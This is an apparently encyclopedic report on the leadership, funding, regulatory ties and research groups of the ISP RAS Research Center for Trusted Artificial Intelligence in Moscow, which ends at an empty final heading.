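# Leadership and structure of the ISP RAS Research Center for Trusted Artificial Intelligence

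## What the Centre is and where it sits in the institute

The Research Center for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (the Centre) is a research unit in Moscow that develops methods and software for finding and countering weaknesses in AI systems. It dates from 2021 and is part of the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming (ISP RAS), a state body within the Russian Academy of Sciences that works on compilers, operating systems and tools that search code for flaws. Arutyun Avetisyan directs the institute, and Denis Turdakov reportedly manages the Centre. The Centre's first funding came through the federal project "Artificial Intelligence". Some of the Centre's results go into rules that a Russian security regulator oversees.

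### The institute

ISP RAS opened on 25 January 1994. It grew out of two departments, System Programming and Numerical Software, at the Academy's Institute for Cybernetics Problems, and belongs to the Academy's Division of Mathematical Sciences. Its main departments cover compiler technology, computing systems architecture, information systems, software engineering, software development tools, system programming and theoretical computer science. None has AI in its name, and the closest to the field is probably Information Systems, where staff work on databases, text mining and information retrieval.

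In *Доверенный искусственный интеллект* ("Trusted Artificial Intelligence"), published in the Academy's journal, Avetisyan (2024) wrote that the Centre was set up because the institute's existing tools cannot fully check a trained model. ISP RAS has developed tools for secure programming since 2002. They can check the source code of a machine-learning framework, the library on which developers build models, much as they check any other code. But a model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers it has learned from data, and someone can poison that data without leaving a faulty line of code.

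The United States sanctioned ISP RAS on 30 October 2024, in a round that covered 275 people and organisations. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024) lists the institute under Executive Order 14024, for operating in the technology sector of the Russian economy. As grounds, the Treasury cites one of the institute's clients, Security Code, a company already under US sanctions whose own clients include the Russian ministries of defence and internal affairs. It also cites an unnamed entity that has cooperated with Russian military and intelligence authorities on cyber intelligence, but the wording leaves unclear whether this entity is a client of the institute or of Security Code. The entry doesn't mention AI or the Centre, and the Treasury listed several other Academy institutes the same day. Under the sanctions,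 Americans may not supply goods or services to ISP RAS, or receive them from it, without a licence or an exemption.

### What "trusted AI" means

"Trusted AI" is a term of Russian policy, and the Centre had it in its name before the state defined it. Presidential Decree No. 124 added the definition on 15 February 2024, when it amended the 2019 national AI strategy. *Безопасная разработка технологий ИИ* ("Secure Development of AI Technologies"; Padaryan, 2025), a set of slides by the head of an ISP RAS laboratory, reproduces the Russian text. It defines trusted AI technologies as those that meet security standards and whose developers took account of objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics. Their use must also exclude any possibility of harming people, violating their basic rights and freedoms, or damaging the interests of society and the state. No technology could meet this standard if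 it were read literally, so the definition works better as a list of concerns.

In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, conference slides from October 2024, Avetisyan (2024) divided those concerns into two groups. The first is cybersecurity, which covers attacks, backdoors and faults in development. The second, which he called "sociologic and humanitarian", covers the honesty of generative AI and the misleading of public opinion. He stated that cybersecurity supplies only part of the trust that AI needs. The institute's background is in security, however, and a footnote on software in general in Avetisyan (2025), *Системное программирование и технологии создания доверенных систем* ("System Programming and Technologies for Creating Trusted Systems"), equates trustedness with security.

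English-language writers mean something a little different by "AI safety", though the two fields overlap a lot. Both include adversarial attacks (small changes to an input that make a model err), hidden backdoors, bias, and methods for explaining what a model does. But AI safety usually also covers alignment, the problem of getting a capable system to pursue the goals its makers intended, and the risk that people lose control of such a system. Neither appears among Avetisyan's two sides. The closest thing is a rule on Padaryan's slides that AI must not take the final decision where life or health depends on it. The omission follows from Avetisyan's view of "strong" AI, meaning AI with human-level abilities across the board. In 2024 his article put it in the very distant future, and his October slides listed it as something that "doesn't exist". AI has advanced a lot since then. Still, the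 people at ISP RAS do not seem to separate the two fields. Padaryan's timeline of trusted AI includes the US Center for AI Safety, which is best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction.

The Russian definition protects the interests of the state, so the social side differs more than the shared vocabulary suggests. The Centre and a research centre at RANEPA, the Russian presidential academy, built a test for language models called SLAVA. It has about 14,000 questions, many from official examinations, on subjects such as history, political science and the fundamentals of national security. Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov (2026) write in *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ* ("Developing Secure Software That Implements AI Technologies") that the test draws on official sources close to the Russian state's position. A model therefore loses marks for departing from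 the official answer on Russian history, which few English-language researchers would count as a safety failure.

### Legal form

Accounts of the Centre's founding suggest that it is part of ISP RAS rather than a separate institute, although it has its own name, web page and programme of work. Turdakov, Avetisyan and colleagues (2022), in *Доверенный искусственный интеллект*, wrote that the Centre arose in 2021 "на базе" ISP RAS, literally "on the base of" it, which is the usual Russian phrase for a unit hosted by an existing organisation. Avetisyan's article describes it as set up "in" the institute, with support from the Ministry of Economic Development.

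No document establishes whether the Centre is a legal entity, a department or a funded programme, but the evidence leans towards a programme within the institute. The 2022 paper lists ISP RAS, not the Centre, as the affiliation of its contributors from the institute. When the state awarded new grants in 2025, other recipients named the institute, not the Centre, as a winner. The institute can certainly hold a grant, since the Russian Science Foundation's *Перечень поддержанных проектов по итогам конкурса 2025 года*, a list of funded projects, gives its full title as a federal state budgetary institution of science.

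*Research Center of the Trusted Artificial Intelligence ISP RAS*, a page in the Russian mathematics directory Math-Net.Ru, conflicts with the other entries by listing the Centre as an organisation and ISP RAS as one of its "divisions". This is backwards, since the institute is 27 years older than the Centre, and it probably reflects how the directory links its records. A founding order or charter could still show that the Centre is a formal department. Without one, the safest description is a state-funded programme with its own name, for which the institute is legally responsible.

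The English abstract of the 2022 paper, listed on Math-Net.Ru as Turdakov, Avetisyan and colleagues (2022), *Trusted artificial intelligence*, mistranslates the name of the Centre's home institute as the "Institute for Systems Analysis". The Russian original has ISP RAS. The Institute for Systems Analysis is a separate body, part of the Academy's Federal Research Center "Computer Science and Control", and two of the paper's twenty authors list it as an affiliation. The translator may have misread an abbreviation, since the two institutes' Russian initials, ИСП and ИСА, differ by one letter. The website of AIRI, a Moscow AI institute, repeats the error. It lists the paper under Oseledets, Khachay and colleagues (2023), *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, with the authors in reverse order and the date of the English edition.

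### Money and timetable

The federal project has funded AI research centres in rounds, which Russian officials call waves. The first, in October 2021, had six winners, according to ITMO, a St Petersburg university that was one of them. Padaryan described the Centre as a "first wave" centre that received state support under the project. Neither source gives the amount it received.

The third wave, in June 2025, is better documented. Nineteen centres applied and seven won. HSE, one of the winners, includes ISP RAS among the seven on its page *AI Research Centre*. Skoltech (2025), another winner, reported that each gets about 301 million roubles for 2025 and 375 million for 2026, a total of about 676 million roubles (8 to 9 million US dollars at mid-2025 exchange rates). Winners must sign an agreement with the Ministry of Economic Development, and a project office at the Skolkovo Foundation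 supervises them. Industrial partners must cover at least 30% of the budget each year. If that is a share of the whole budget, including the grant, ISP RAS has to raise at least 290 million roubles from companies over the two years. If it is a share of the grant alone, the minimum is about 200 million.

The 2025 award probably funds the same Centre. Four months before the result, Padaryan's slides on the Centre listed plans for the "third wave", which were to develop its technology further against new threats and pass it to industry. Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov later showed a roadmap for tools "in the Centre for Trusted AI" that starts in the third quarter of 2025, right after the award, and runs to the third quarter of 2026. At ITMO, the 2025 grant went to the centre that had won in 2021. However, HSE named the institute as the winner and did not mention the Centre, so the award could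 support something new.

The slides Avetisyan presented on 21 October 2024 set out a three-stage plan for the Centre. From 2022 to 2024 it was to lay a scientific foundation and build its first tools. From 2025 to 2027 it is to put them into use and adapt them to different parts of the economy. Mass deployment, in Russia and abroad, is planned for 2028 to 2030. The plan extends well beyond the funding, since the third-wave grant covers only the first two years of the second stage. The US sanctions, which came nine days after the presentation, also made deployment abroad harder.

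### FSTEC and the draft standard

The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC) regulates much of Russia's information security and answers to the Ministry of Defence. Its link with the Centre seems to have grown closer over time. According to Avetisyan's October 2023 slides, *Доверенный искусственный интеллект*, the Centre was keeping FSTEC informed of its research and interim results. It had also drafted criteria for trust in AI systems, under item 46 of its programme, and was waiting for FSTEC to issue an official document. A year later, Avetisyan reported that the Centre's results were contributing to regulations on trusted AI under FSTEC's guidance. These accounts come from ISP RAS staff, who have some reason to emphasise their usefulness to the regulator.

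The clearest product so far is a draft national standard for the secure development of AI software. ISP RAS wrote it within Technical Committee 362, FSTEC's standards committee on information protection, and Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov presented it in May 2026. It extends an existing standard for secure software, GOST R 56939-2024, to AI models and the software that runs them, including agents and the filters that restrict a model's output. It sets requirements for how developers work and leaves the rest of an AI system's life cycle to other rules.

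Two of its processes are specific to AI. The first is managing training data, which requires developers to protect the data's storage, analyse the data for security problems and have more than one person label it. The second requires them to protect the training environment, use trusted machine-learning frameworks and measure the quality of training. In May the presenters hoped for adoption within the year, though they called that plan optimistic.

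Their argument for the draft is sensible. They wrote that regulation has to rest on what technology can do, and that people already ignore AI rules that lack clear criteria or a means of checking compliance, so requirements need tools to go with them. But the tools they listed were the institute's own, including TrustFlow and TrustTorch, its hardened versions of the popular frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch. The institute therefore drafts the requirement for trusted frameworks and also makes trusted frameworks, which is a conflict of interest even if competitors can meet the standard just as well.

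ISP RAS also works on AI rules through a consortium on AI security, formed in 2024 with the digital ministry's support. ISP RAS founded it with the Academy of Cryptography and NTC CK, a non-profit technology centre. ISP RAS leads the working group on secure development, and the security company Positive Technologies leads the one on legislation.

### The Linux kernel centre

The institute also houses another centre that outsiders can easily confuse with this one. It studies the security of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and of other basic software. FSTEC heads it, and universities and more than 60 companies and other organisations take part. According to Avetisyan, by October 2024 the centre's members maintained their own branches of Linux and had written more than 500 patches, 380 of which the kernel's international maintainers had accepted.

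Avetisyan referred to a technology centre for research on Linux kernel security in 2023, a centre for trusted system software in his 2024 article and a "system programming technology center" in his October 2024 slides. These are probably one body, which may also include a smaller centre for other critical components. His 2023 slides show the Linux centre and the trusted AI Centre as separate units. FSTEC runs the Linux centre, whereas its role with the trusted AI Centre, as far as the record shows, is to receive results and guide the regulations that draw on them.

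### State backing and independence

The state provides the Centre with customers as well as grants. According to Padaryan, by February 2025 a state customer was trying out TrustFlow and TrustTorch, and TrustTorch had passed state tests as part of a larger product. The Centre has also been making a trusted version of Talisman, the institute's platform for collecting and analysing information. According to Avetisyan's 2023 slides, Talisman's deployments were worth more than 300 million roubles, including licences sold under the state defence order. State customers help the Centre get its tools used, and defence buyers are part of the market for at least one of its main products.

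In his article, Avetisyan argues for staying close to the state. He says that good technology is not enough, that companies have to stop competing over basic software and maintain it together, and that the Academy is the body that can bring government, business and science together to do this. He uses "independence" to mean technological independence, Russia's ability to maintain its own software. He does not discuss whether researchers who depend on state grants are free to publish findings unwelcome to the state. The Treasury's case against the institute is based on the institute's clients and does not address research freedom either.

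The effect of state backing on the Centre's independence therefore has to be inferred. One ministry funds the Centre, and a security agency helps turn its results into rules. Scientists have some say in where the money goes, since the government chose the third-wave winners using priorities that leading Russian researchers had set in 2024. Part of the work has also been checked by outsiders. The developers who maintain PyTorch and TensorFlow, who are independent of the Russian state, have accepted patches from the Centre, which is decent evidence that its work on code is sound. SLAVA has had no comparable test, and it uses the state's own answers as its standard.

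## Who runs the Centre

Arutyun Avetisyan is director of ISP RAS and scientific director of the Centre. Denis Turdakov is reportedly head of the Centre, though the evidence for this is indirect.

### What each post decides

The director of a Russian academic institute normally signs its contracts and grant agreements, hires and dismisses staff, approves the budget and decides which departments exist. At ISP RAS, those powers would cover the Centre's agreements and state funding.

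A scientific director decides what a unit should study and vouches for the quality of its results, but often has no authority over money or staff. Some Russian institutes give the post to a senior scholar who has stepped back from management, but Avetisyan still manages the whole institute.

The head of a centre assigns the work, supervises the staff and prepares the reports that funders require. If the Centre is a programme rather than a department, its head may be more like a project leader whose post lasts as long as the grant.

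This is the usual division, but each institute sets its own in its charter and internal orders. ISP RAS may therefore differ, particularly in who makes the final decisions on the Centre's projects.

### Arutyun Avetisyan

Arutyun I. Avetisyan is both director of ISP RAS and scientific director of the Centre, according to his profile on the institute's website in July 2026. He is also deputy president of the Russian Academy of Sciences for digital transformation, and scientific director of three system programming laboratories, in Veliky Novgorod, Orel and Yerevan. He is editor-in-chief of two journals, *Programming and Computer Software* and *Proceedings of ISP RAS*, and heads three university departments. With ten other posts, he is unlikely to manage the Centre day to day, so much of its practical direction probably falls to whoever heads it.

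Avetisyan is also a corresponding member of the Academy of Cryptography, which founded the consortium on AI security with ISP RAS and one other body.

Avetisyan seldom uses his title at the Centre and, at least in public, does not separate that role from his post as director of ISP RAS. He signed both of his 2024 articles on AI as deputy president of the Academy and director of ISP RAS. His slides from October 2024, January 2025 and February 2025 list him as director and academician. In *Новые инструменты защиты от «отравления» баз данных для обучения ИИ создали в ИСП РАН* ("ISP RAS Has Created New Tools to Protect AI Training Databases from 'Poisoning'"), the Russian news site WWW1 (2024) reported in December 2024 on work by the Centre's specialists, and Avetisyan spoke for them as director of the institute.

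He specialises in compilers, which turn source code into instructions a processor can run, and in program analysis, which searches software for flaws automatically. ISP RAS credits him with improvements to GCC and LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers, and with a set of LLVM-based tools that went into the Tizen mobile platform. The best-known result of his work in program analysis is Svace, which examines source code without running it. Its users include Samsung, Huawei and Kaspersky Lab.

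His profile lists program analysis, software security, compilers, and parallel and distributed computing as his research interests. It does not list AI, but he has worked on machine learning. Of the five publications the profile highlights, one is about the automatic reading of electrocardiograms and another is about neural networks that work on encrypted data.

### From compilers to trusted AI

Avetisyan treats AI as a new kind of software that shares a problem with ordinary programs. His 2024 article in the Academy's *Herald*, based on a talk at the Academy's general meeting in December 2023, starts with ordinary programs, which have grown so large that errors are inevitable. Debian, a free operating system, has almost two billion lines of code. An accidental error is also very hard to tell from a planted backdoor. Avetisyan gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in a common encryption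 library that let attackers read passwords from a server's memory. When it was discovered after two years, half a million websites were vulnerable. He concludes that firewalls and antivirus software cannot be enough, and that developers have to remove flaws while writing the program.

Avetisyan's older work applies directly to machine-learning frameworks, which have the same problem as any other large program. PyTorch has more than 7 million lines of code and TensorFlow more than 10 million. The institute ran Svace on both, along with a tool that feeds a program unusual inputs to make it fail. Kaspersky now uses the results, TrustTorch and TrustFlow, in a product that detects anomalies.

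He also believes that a company can't protect a model by keeping it secret. An attacker can often fool a hidden model with a misleading input built on another one. Most researchers who study adversarial attacks share this view.

The comparison with ordinary software is weaker for the trained model itself, because poisoning may not leave a faulty line of code to find. Avetisyan still wants Russia to combine self-regulation with mandatory state certification, depending on how people use a system, and to base the certification on advanced software tools. In the same article, he writes that no generally accepted tools for developing secure AI exist yet. Certifiers would therefore have to wait for better tools or check only the parts of a system they already can.

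The article also proposes a national research programme, shared repositories of trusted AI tools, and more training of cybersecurity specialists. A government strategy session under Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin backed the idea of the repositories in September 2023. All of the proposals would probably bring work to ISP RAS, so the institute's director is not a neutral judge of them, though they may still be good.

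In his October 2024 talk at an international conference, Avetisyan went further and argued that a country can write its own AI rules only if it has its own technology. This seems too strong. His own slides describe the European Union's AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024 while relying heavily on American models. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a regulator needs its own experts and tools to check whether companies comply. The Centre offers FSTEC roughly this service.

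### The social side

Avetisyan is weaker on the social risks of AI. His second *Herald* article of 2024, *Искусственный интеллект в гуманитарной сфере* ("Artificial Intelligence in the Humanitarian Sphere"), came out of a talk to the Academy's presidium that March. It lists six threats: loss of privacy, inequality, dependence on technology, propaganda, unclear responsibility for harm, and ethical dilemmas. His October slides list the same six in the same order under the line "Let's ask the AI itself!", but the article does not mention an AI as their source. The list is reasonable but generic, and it does not draw on the Centre's findings.

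The EU sorts AI systems by risk, and in that article Avetisyan argues that technical methods and tools are enough to regulate the limited-risk and high-risk groups. But the high-risk group includes medical devices and driverless cars, and engineers cannot settle by technical means alone how much risk a patient or a pedestrian should bear. Avetisyan would add a "humanitarian approach" only for systems that a state might ban outright, such as social scoring, because each society has its own idea of what is unacceptable. This helps explain how a security institute came to help build SLAVA, a test based on Russian official answers.

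He does want help from other fields, and proposed a permanent working group on AI in the humanities, led by the Academy. He also proposed grants for researchers from "friendly" countries and rules that would let researchers collect open data from the internet without hindrance. The data proposal is in some tension with his concern about the first threat on his list, since people's posts on social networks are often both open and personal.

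He remains concerned about deception. In October 2024 he described a Hong Kong employee who transferred 25.6 million dollars after a video call in which every other participant was fake. On 2 December 2026 the broadcaster Moskva 24 reported, in *Академик РАН назвал новую опасность развития ИИ* ("Academician Names a New Danger of AI Development"), his view that people can no longer trust their senses because of AI. He added that modern technology calls for rethinking both security and business processes. He expressed his concern more strongly in 2026 than in 2024. Neither remark shows whether he still considers human-level AI a distant prospect.

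### Is Denis Turdakov the head?

Turdakov comes from a different part of computer science. ISP RAS's undated page *About Information Systems Group* lists him as "Head of the Department", with a doctorate. The group works on databases, extracting information from text, and analysing social networks. Its methods include matching one person's accounts across several networks and estimating users' age, education, and religious and political beliefs from their messages. Researchers can use these methods to study society, but a state or a company can also use them to profile people, which the head of a centre for trusted AI would need to take seriously.

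His recent papers are mostly practical. Math-Net.Ru's *Turdakov, Denis Yur'evich* lists 19 articles, including one from 2024 on automating replies to tax requests. Another from that year is about the prospects for a "trusted information analytical system", which is probably Talisman or something close to it. If he does head the Centre, his knowledge of data and language complements Avetisyan's knowledge of code.

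The best evidence that Turdakov heads the Centre is the 2022 paper that set out its programme, which lists him first and as the contact for readers. The other nineteen authors follow in nearly alphabetical order, starting with Avetisyan, the institute's director, so Turdakov was deliberately placed first, as one would expect for the person in charge of the work.

Other sources partly support this. Math-Net.Ru's page *Turdakov Denis Yur'evich* lists him at the Centre, ISP RAS and two universities. In May 2026 he and two others presented the draft standard on secure AI software. Avetisyan's second *Herald* article lists a joint study with the Academy's Institute of Psychology that looked for links between people's online behaviour and their psychological traits, using more than 750,000 posts on the social network VKontakte. This is very close to the work of Turdakov's group.

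This evidence doesn't establish that Turdakov heads the Centre. A paper's first author may simply have written most of it. The Math-Net listing is weak evidence, because Math-Net.Ru had 162 people under the Centre in 2025. The post could also have changed hands since the 2022 paper. Padaryan, the laboratory head, presented the Centre's plans in February 2025, but that doesn't show he heads it either. Turdakov is by far the most likely candidate, but "reportedly" should stay until an appointment order, a grant agreement or a page from the Centre names him as head.

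### Turdakov and Semenov

Even Turdakov's post at the institute is not entirely clear. A second ISP RAS page, headed "Information Systems Department", lists Vitaly Semenov as head. The newest news item on that page is from August 2019. Turdakov's page seems even older, since it describes Apache Spark, a data-processing system that was new in the early 2010s, as one of the most promising projects in its field.

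The staff lists count against the possibility that Semenov succeeded Turdakov. Semenov's page lists nine staff members and two students, but not Turdakov or Sergey Kuznetsov, the chief researcher on Turdakov's page. A new head might replace a few people, but would be unlikely to replace the whole department, including senior researchers.

More likely, these are two separate teams and one page has the wrong heading. The institute's menu lists another department, for "System integration and multi-disciplinary collaborative environments", and Semenov may well head that one. Turdakov would then be the head of Information Systems, at least when the institute wrote his page. The mix-up has little bearing on the Centre, because neither page mentions the Centre and a department head could run it as a second job or hand the department to someone else.

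### Oversight inside the institute

Avetisyan is both the Centre's scientific director and the institute's director, which removes a check on the Centre's research. A scientific director who wanted to pursue a weak line of research would normally have to persuade the institute's director to support it. The head of the Centre is in an even harder position, because anyone who disagreed with Avetisyan about the science would have to appeal to him as director.

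There are good reasons to combine the posts. The director is legally responsible for the Centre either way, and a scientific director with no power over the budget may be ignored. Combining them also prevents a power struggle between two bosses in a young unit. The arrangement is probably efficient, and Avetisyan knows the security side of the work very well. The risk is greater on the social side, where he has less expertise and nobody above him can correct him.

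His other posts extend the problem, because a researcher at the Centre who fell out with Avetisyan would meet him again at several later stages of a career. He edits the *Proceedings of ISP RAS*, which published Turdakov's 2024 paper on tax requests, and he sits on the institute's thesis committee and the bureau of the institute's division of the Academy. None of this is evidence of misconduct, since editors and committee members can step aside when a colleague's work comes up.

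The institute has bodies that could act as a check on the director. Its website has listed an academic council, which in a Russian institute usually discusses research plans and results, and a dissertation council, which examines candidates for degrees. But the director usually chairs the academic council. Neither Avetisyan's profile nor his two articles mention a deputy head, council or supervisory board for the Centre. This is weak evidence that it lacks them, since biographies and journal articles rarely include such details.

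Stronger checks probably come from outside the Centre. The Ministry of Economic Development and the project office at Skolkovo can ask what the 2025 grant has paid for, and the companies that must cover part of the budget can refuse to pay for tools that don't work. They are all better placed to judge whether the Centre delivers what it promised than whether it is researching the right questions.

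## Research groups and staff

The Center has at least two research groups with named leaders. Anastasia Antsiferova leads one on the robustness of image and video quality measures, and Alexander Gasnikov led one on federated learning in 2024. Several researchers who study graph neural networks also publish under the Center's name. ISP RAS does not seem to have published a headcount for the Center.

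A research direction is a line of work in the Centre's programme and may not have its own team. A group is a set of named people under a leader, while a partner is a team that works for another organisation. Partners produced a good part of the Centre's early results.

### The programme in 2022

The fullest account of the programme is the 2022 paper by Turdakov and colleagues, which is closer to a progress report than a research article. The journal accepted it four days after receiving it and printed it under a heading for the results of AI research centres.

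One direction was to make secured versions of PyTorch and TensorFlow. Staff focused on the code that loads trained models, since developers often download models from unverified sources. Two of the institute's existing tools, Svace and Sydr, found 29 errors, 20 of them in PyTorch. The 2022 paper credits no one by name for this work, but it cites a 2020 article on Sydr with nine authors, of whom only A. N. Fedotov also co-wrote the 2022 paper. The institute's program-analysis staff therefore probably did much of the work, using tools they had built before the Centre existed.

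The work on adversarial attacks relied more on partners. The Centre's staff successfully attacked a system that marks out regions of X-ray images, and models that predict a person's age from gene activity. The models and data came from Innopolis University and Lobachevsky University in Nizhny Novgorod. Researchers from Skoltech worked on defence and proposed a way to estimate how likely a model is to fail when the attack comes from a known probability distribution. Real attacks seldom follow a known distribution, so the estimate applies to few of them.

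The programme had a separate line on hidden backdoors, but Turdakov and colleagues reported no result on them. In early 2024, Avetisyan still described the Centre's defences against invisibly poisoned images as under development. By February 2025, Padaryan was listing among the Centre's products a tool that finds and removes backdoors in pre-trained models. Neither Avetisyan nor Padaryan named the people who did this work.

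For interpretability, the 2022 article describes two methods that need little computation to detect when a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has probably misclassified a text. One measures how far the text lies from the nearest training example in the model's internal representation. The methods come from a conference paper by seven people, none of whom is among the twenty who wrote the 2022 article.

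The benchmarks direction depended on outside researchers more than any other direction did. Turdakov and colleagues described two of its results in detail. Dmitriy Vatolin and three co-authors trained a network to separate people from the background in video, and Valentin Malykh, Sergey Nikolenko and others built a fast method for extracting facts from text. Vatolin listed only Moscow State University (MSU) as his affiliation, Malykh only the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), and Nikolenko only HSE.

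The cloud platform was only a concept in 2022. It was meant to bring the other tools together and run on Asperitas, the institute's own cloud system.

### The platform since 2025

The platform is now the Centre's main product. According to Padaryan's 2025 slides, its core manages the development of machine-learning models, using a method the Centre invented for describing them. It also avoids pickle, a common Python file format whose files can run hidden code when opened.

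According to the roadmap that Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov showed in May 2026, the platform's developers had finished tests for three kinds of attack: misleading inputs, poisoned data and attempts to extract private information. They had added defences only against misleading inputs. The platform could handle images, video, tables and time series, but did not yet support text classification.

This seems to conflict with the earlier slides, because Avetisyan had already listed tests for text classification and tools against backdoors and data theft in October 2024. Most likely, the older tools worked separately and the roadmap tracks their inclusion in a new platform. If so, the Centre has spent part of its third-wave period rebuilding tools it already had, which is normal when research code becomes a product.

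### Antsiferova's group

Antsiferova's group is the best documented. On the undated *people* page of her website, she describes herself as a group leader and senior research scientist, with posts at the MSU Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the Centre. She has led a team of 24 students. The group studies programs that score image and video quality, and how to stop people from fooling those programs.

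Companies use quality scores to compare video encoders, so anyone who can raise a score without improving the picture can make a product look better than it is. Antsiferova says she helped develop such an attack on VMAF, Netflix's quality measure. Google's encoder for the AV1 video format later incorporated it, and Netflix responded with a more robust version of the measure. She does not say whether she did this work at the university or at the Centre.

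Two recent papers show the group's current work. A standard defence adds random noise to an image many times and takes the median score, so that a small malicious change cannot move the result far. But the noise also hides the defects that the program is supposed to notice. Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025), in *FS-IQA*, instead add the noise to the features that a network has already extracted from the image. This improved agreement with human ratings by up to 30.9% compared with earlier defences. They call the defence "certified", which is a little strong, because their limit for a safe change to the image relies on a linear approximation of the network.

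In the other paper, *BiRQA*, Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026) change how the model learns. They keep some unattacked images in each training batch as "anchors" and train the model to rank attacked images correctly against them. They then tested the model on attacks that were not used in training. On one standard dataset, its ranking of images correlated with the human ranking at 0.60 to 0.84, up from 0.30 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement.

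*BiRQA* lists the Centre as an affiliation for all three of its authors. *FS-IQA*, published six months earlier in the same line of research, lists Vatolin and Antsiferova under "ISP RAS" instead, so a search for the Centre's name misses some of the group's work. The group belongs at least as much to MSU as to the Centre. Both papers list the university's AI institute for every author, and Gushchin's contact address is at the university.

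### Gasnikov's team and federated learning

In his 2024 article, Avetisyan wrote that a team at the Centre under the mathematician Gasnikov was working on federated learning, which lets several organisations, such as hospitals, train one model together without showing each other their data. This is the clearest statement by the institute's management that a particular group belongs to the Centre.

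The team focuses mainly on communication overhead, since sending updates between participants can take up to 95% of training time. Avetisyan said its methods had cut this overhead by up to 15 times and training time by up to 5 times. Gasnikov had already contributed to the Centre's programme in 2022, with mathematical methods for finding the best solution when someone tampers with the measurements. He listed ISP RAS and MIPT as his affiliations at the time. Whether he still leads the team in 2026 is unclear.

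The institute also has a federated learning laboratory for young researchers, which is separate from Gasnikov's team, though some people may well belong to both. According to Avetisyan's October 2024 slides, the laboratory is to run from 2024 to 2026 with support from the science ministry, and studies the fast and safe training of language models for medicine. *Сборник технологий* (2024), the ISP RAS technology catalogue, lists the laboratory among the institute's own and lists the Centre separately, so the laboratory belongs to the institute rather than the Centre.

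In a third federated learning project, ISP RAS, Yandex and the Moscow medical school Sechenov University trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from two separate sets of electrocardiograms. The project has no formal connection to the Centre, and the catalogue credits it to the institute's centre for digital biodesign and personalised healthcare.

### Researchers on graph networks

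Kirill Lukyanov (also spelled Lukianov) and a changing set of co-authors study graph neural networks, which learn from connected data such as social networks. *Framework GNN-AID* (Lukianov, Drobyshevskiy et al., 2026) presents free software for explaining, attacking and defending these networks. Lukyanov, Mikhail Drobyshevskiy and Ilya Makarov list the Centre as an affiliation, while the other two authors, Georgii Sazonov and Mikhail Soloviov, list the institute but not the Centre.

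The collaboration goes back at least to 2024, when the institute's *Proceedings* published two of its papers in one issue. In *The defender's dilemma*, Sazonov, Lukyanov and Meleshin (2024) asked whether defences against different attacks can work together, a practical question for a platform that offers several defences at once. In *Is AI interpretability safe*, Sazonov, Lukyanov and colleagues (2024) studied how making a model easier to explain affects its security. In *Robustness questions the interpretability of graph neural networks*, Lukyanov, Sazonov and colleagues (2025) compared six network designs to see how defences affect explanations.

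The four papers form a sustained line of work, but none names a group or a leader. Lukyanov is an author of all four. Makarov is listed last on three, often the senior author's position in machine-learning papers, but he also has a post at AIRI. The researchers are most safely described as a team of regular collaborators, some of whom work for the Centre.

### Joint projects

SLAVA, which tests language models on Russian history and politics, is the institute's joint project that can best be attributed to the Centre. In slides from October 2024, Avetisyan credited it to the Centre and RANEPA's AI research centre. In 2026, Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov credited it to RANEPA and ISP RAS. RANEPA hosts the public version of the questions on its account, so it seems to control at least that part of the project.

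The same partners have also built GRACE-LLM, a larger system for testing language models. It generates questions and rewords them without changing their meaning, which helps show whether a model knows an answer or has only memorised a phrase. It can test more than 50 models, and its tests include SLAVA. Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov credited GRACE-LLM to specialists from RANEPA and ISP RAS, without naming the Centre.

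The watermarking project with the Academy's Steklov Mathematical Institute runs from 2024 to 2026 and aims to develop hidden marks that distinguish AI-generated data from real data. Avetisyan presented it in his talk on trusted AI but did not attribute it to the Centre, and no other document does. Until one does, it should count as a project of ISP RAS. Its subject clearly overlaps with the Centre's, and Avetisyan, who runs both ISP RAS and the Centre, may see little reason to separate their work.

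### Counting the authors of the 2022 paper

Affiliations are the best public evidence of who works with the Centre, but the 2022 paper shows that they are an imperfect guide. In the Russian original, ten of the twenty authors list ISP RAS, and five of those ten (Turdakov, Avetisyan, Gasnikov, Drobyshevskiy and Andrey Perminov) also list MSU, MIPT or HSE. Of the other ten, five list MSU, two Skoltech, one MIPT, one HSE and one a mathematics institute in the Urals.

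Twelve of the twenty list at least one of MSU, MIPT and HSE, which shows that the Centre's programme was a joint effort from early on, with universities supplying many of its contributors.

The listed affiliations do not show who paid these people or how much time they spent working for the Centre. Someone with two affiliations may have two jobs, or may be a student at one institution and an employee at the other. No author lists the Centre, so the ten from ISP RAS are not necessarily Centre staff. The count may also miss people from the institute. Fedotov lists only MSU, although he co-wrote the article on Sydr, one of the institute's main tools.

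The twenty people listed also seem to represent their teams rather than make up the full staff. Skoltech's certification method has six authors, but only Ivan Oseledets is listed, and Vatolin is the only one of the four who worked on separating people from the background.

Affiliations also change from paper to paper, as they did for three of the 2022 authors:

| Researcher | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
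|---|---|---|---|
| Antsiferova | ISP RAS | ISP RAS, MSU AI institute, Innopolis | The Centre, MSU AI institute, Innopolis |
| Vatolin | MSU | ISP RAS, MSU AI institute, MSU | The Centre, MSU AI institute, MSU |
| Drobyshevskiy | ISP RAS, MIPT | The Centre, ISP RAS | The Centre, ISP RAS |

Vatolin may have taken a post at ISP RAS after 2022, or he may have left an existing affiliation off the earlier paper. The change from "ISP RAS" to "the Centre" probably reflects new labelling more than new jobs, because a project that reports its publications to a funder has a reason to ask contributors to name it.

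Some affiliations are mistakes. In the preprint of *Framework GNN-AID*, Lukyanov, Drobyshevskiy and colleagues (2025) listed Makarov at MSU and Sazonov at MIPT. The published version lists Makarov at AIRI and Sazonov at MSU. The preprint also lists AIRI without assigning it to anyone, so the affiliation numbers for Makarov and Sazonov were almost certainly off by one.

### How many people work there?

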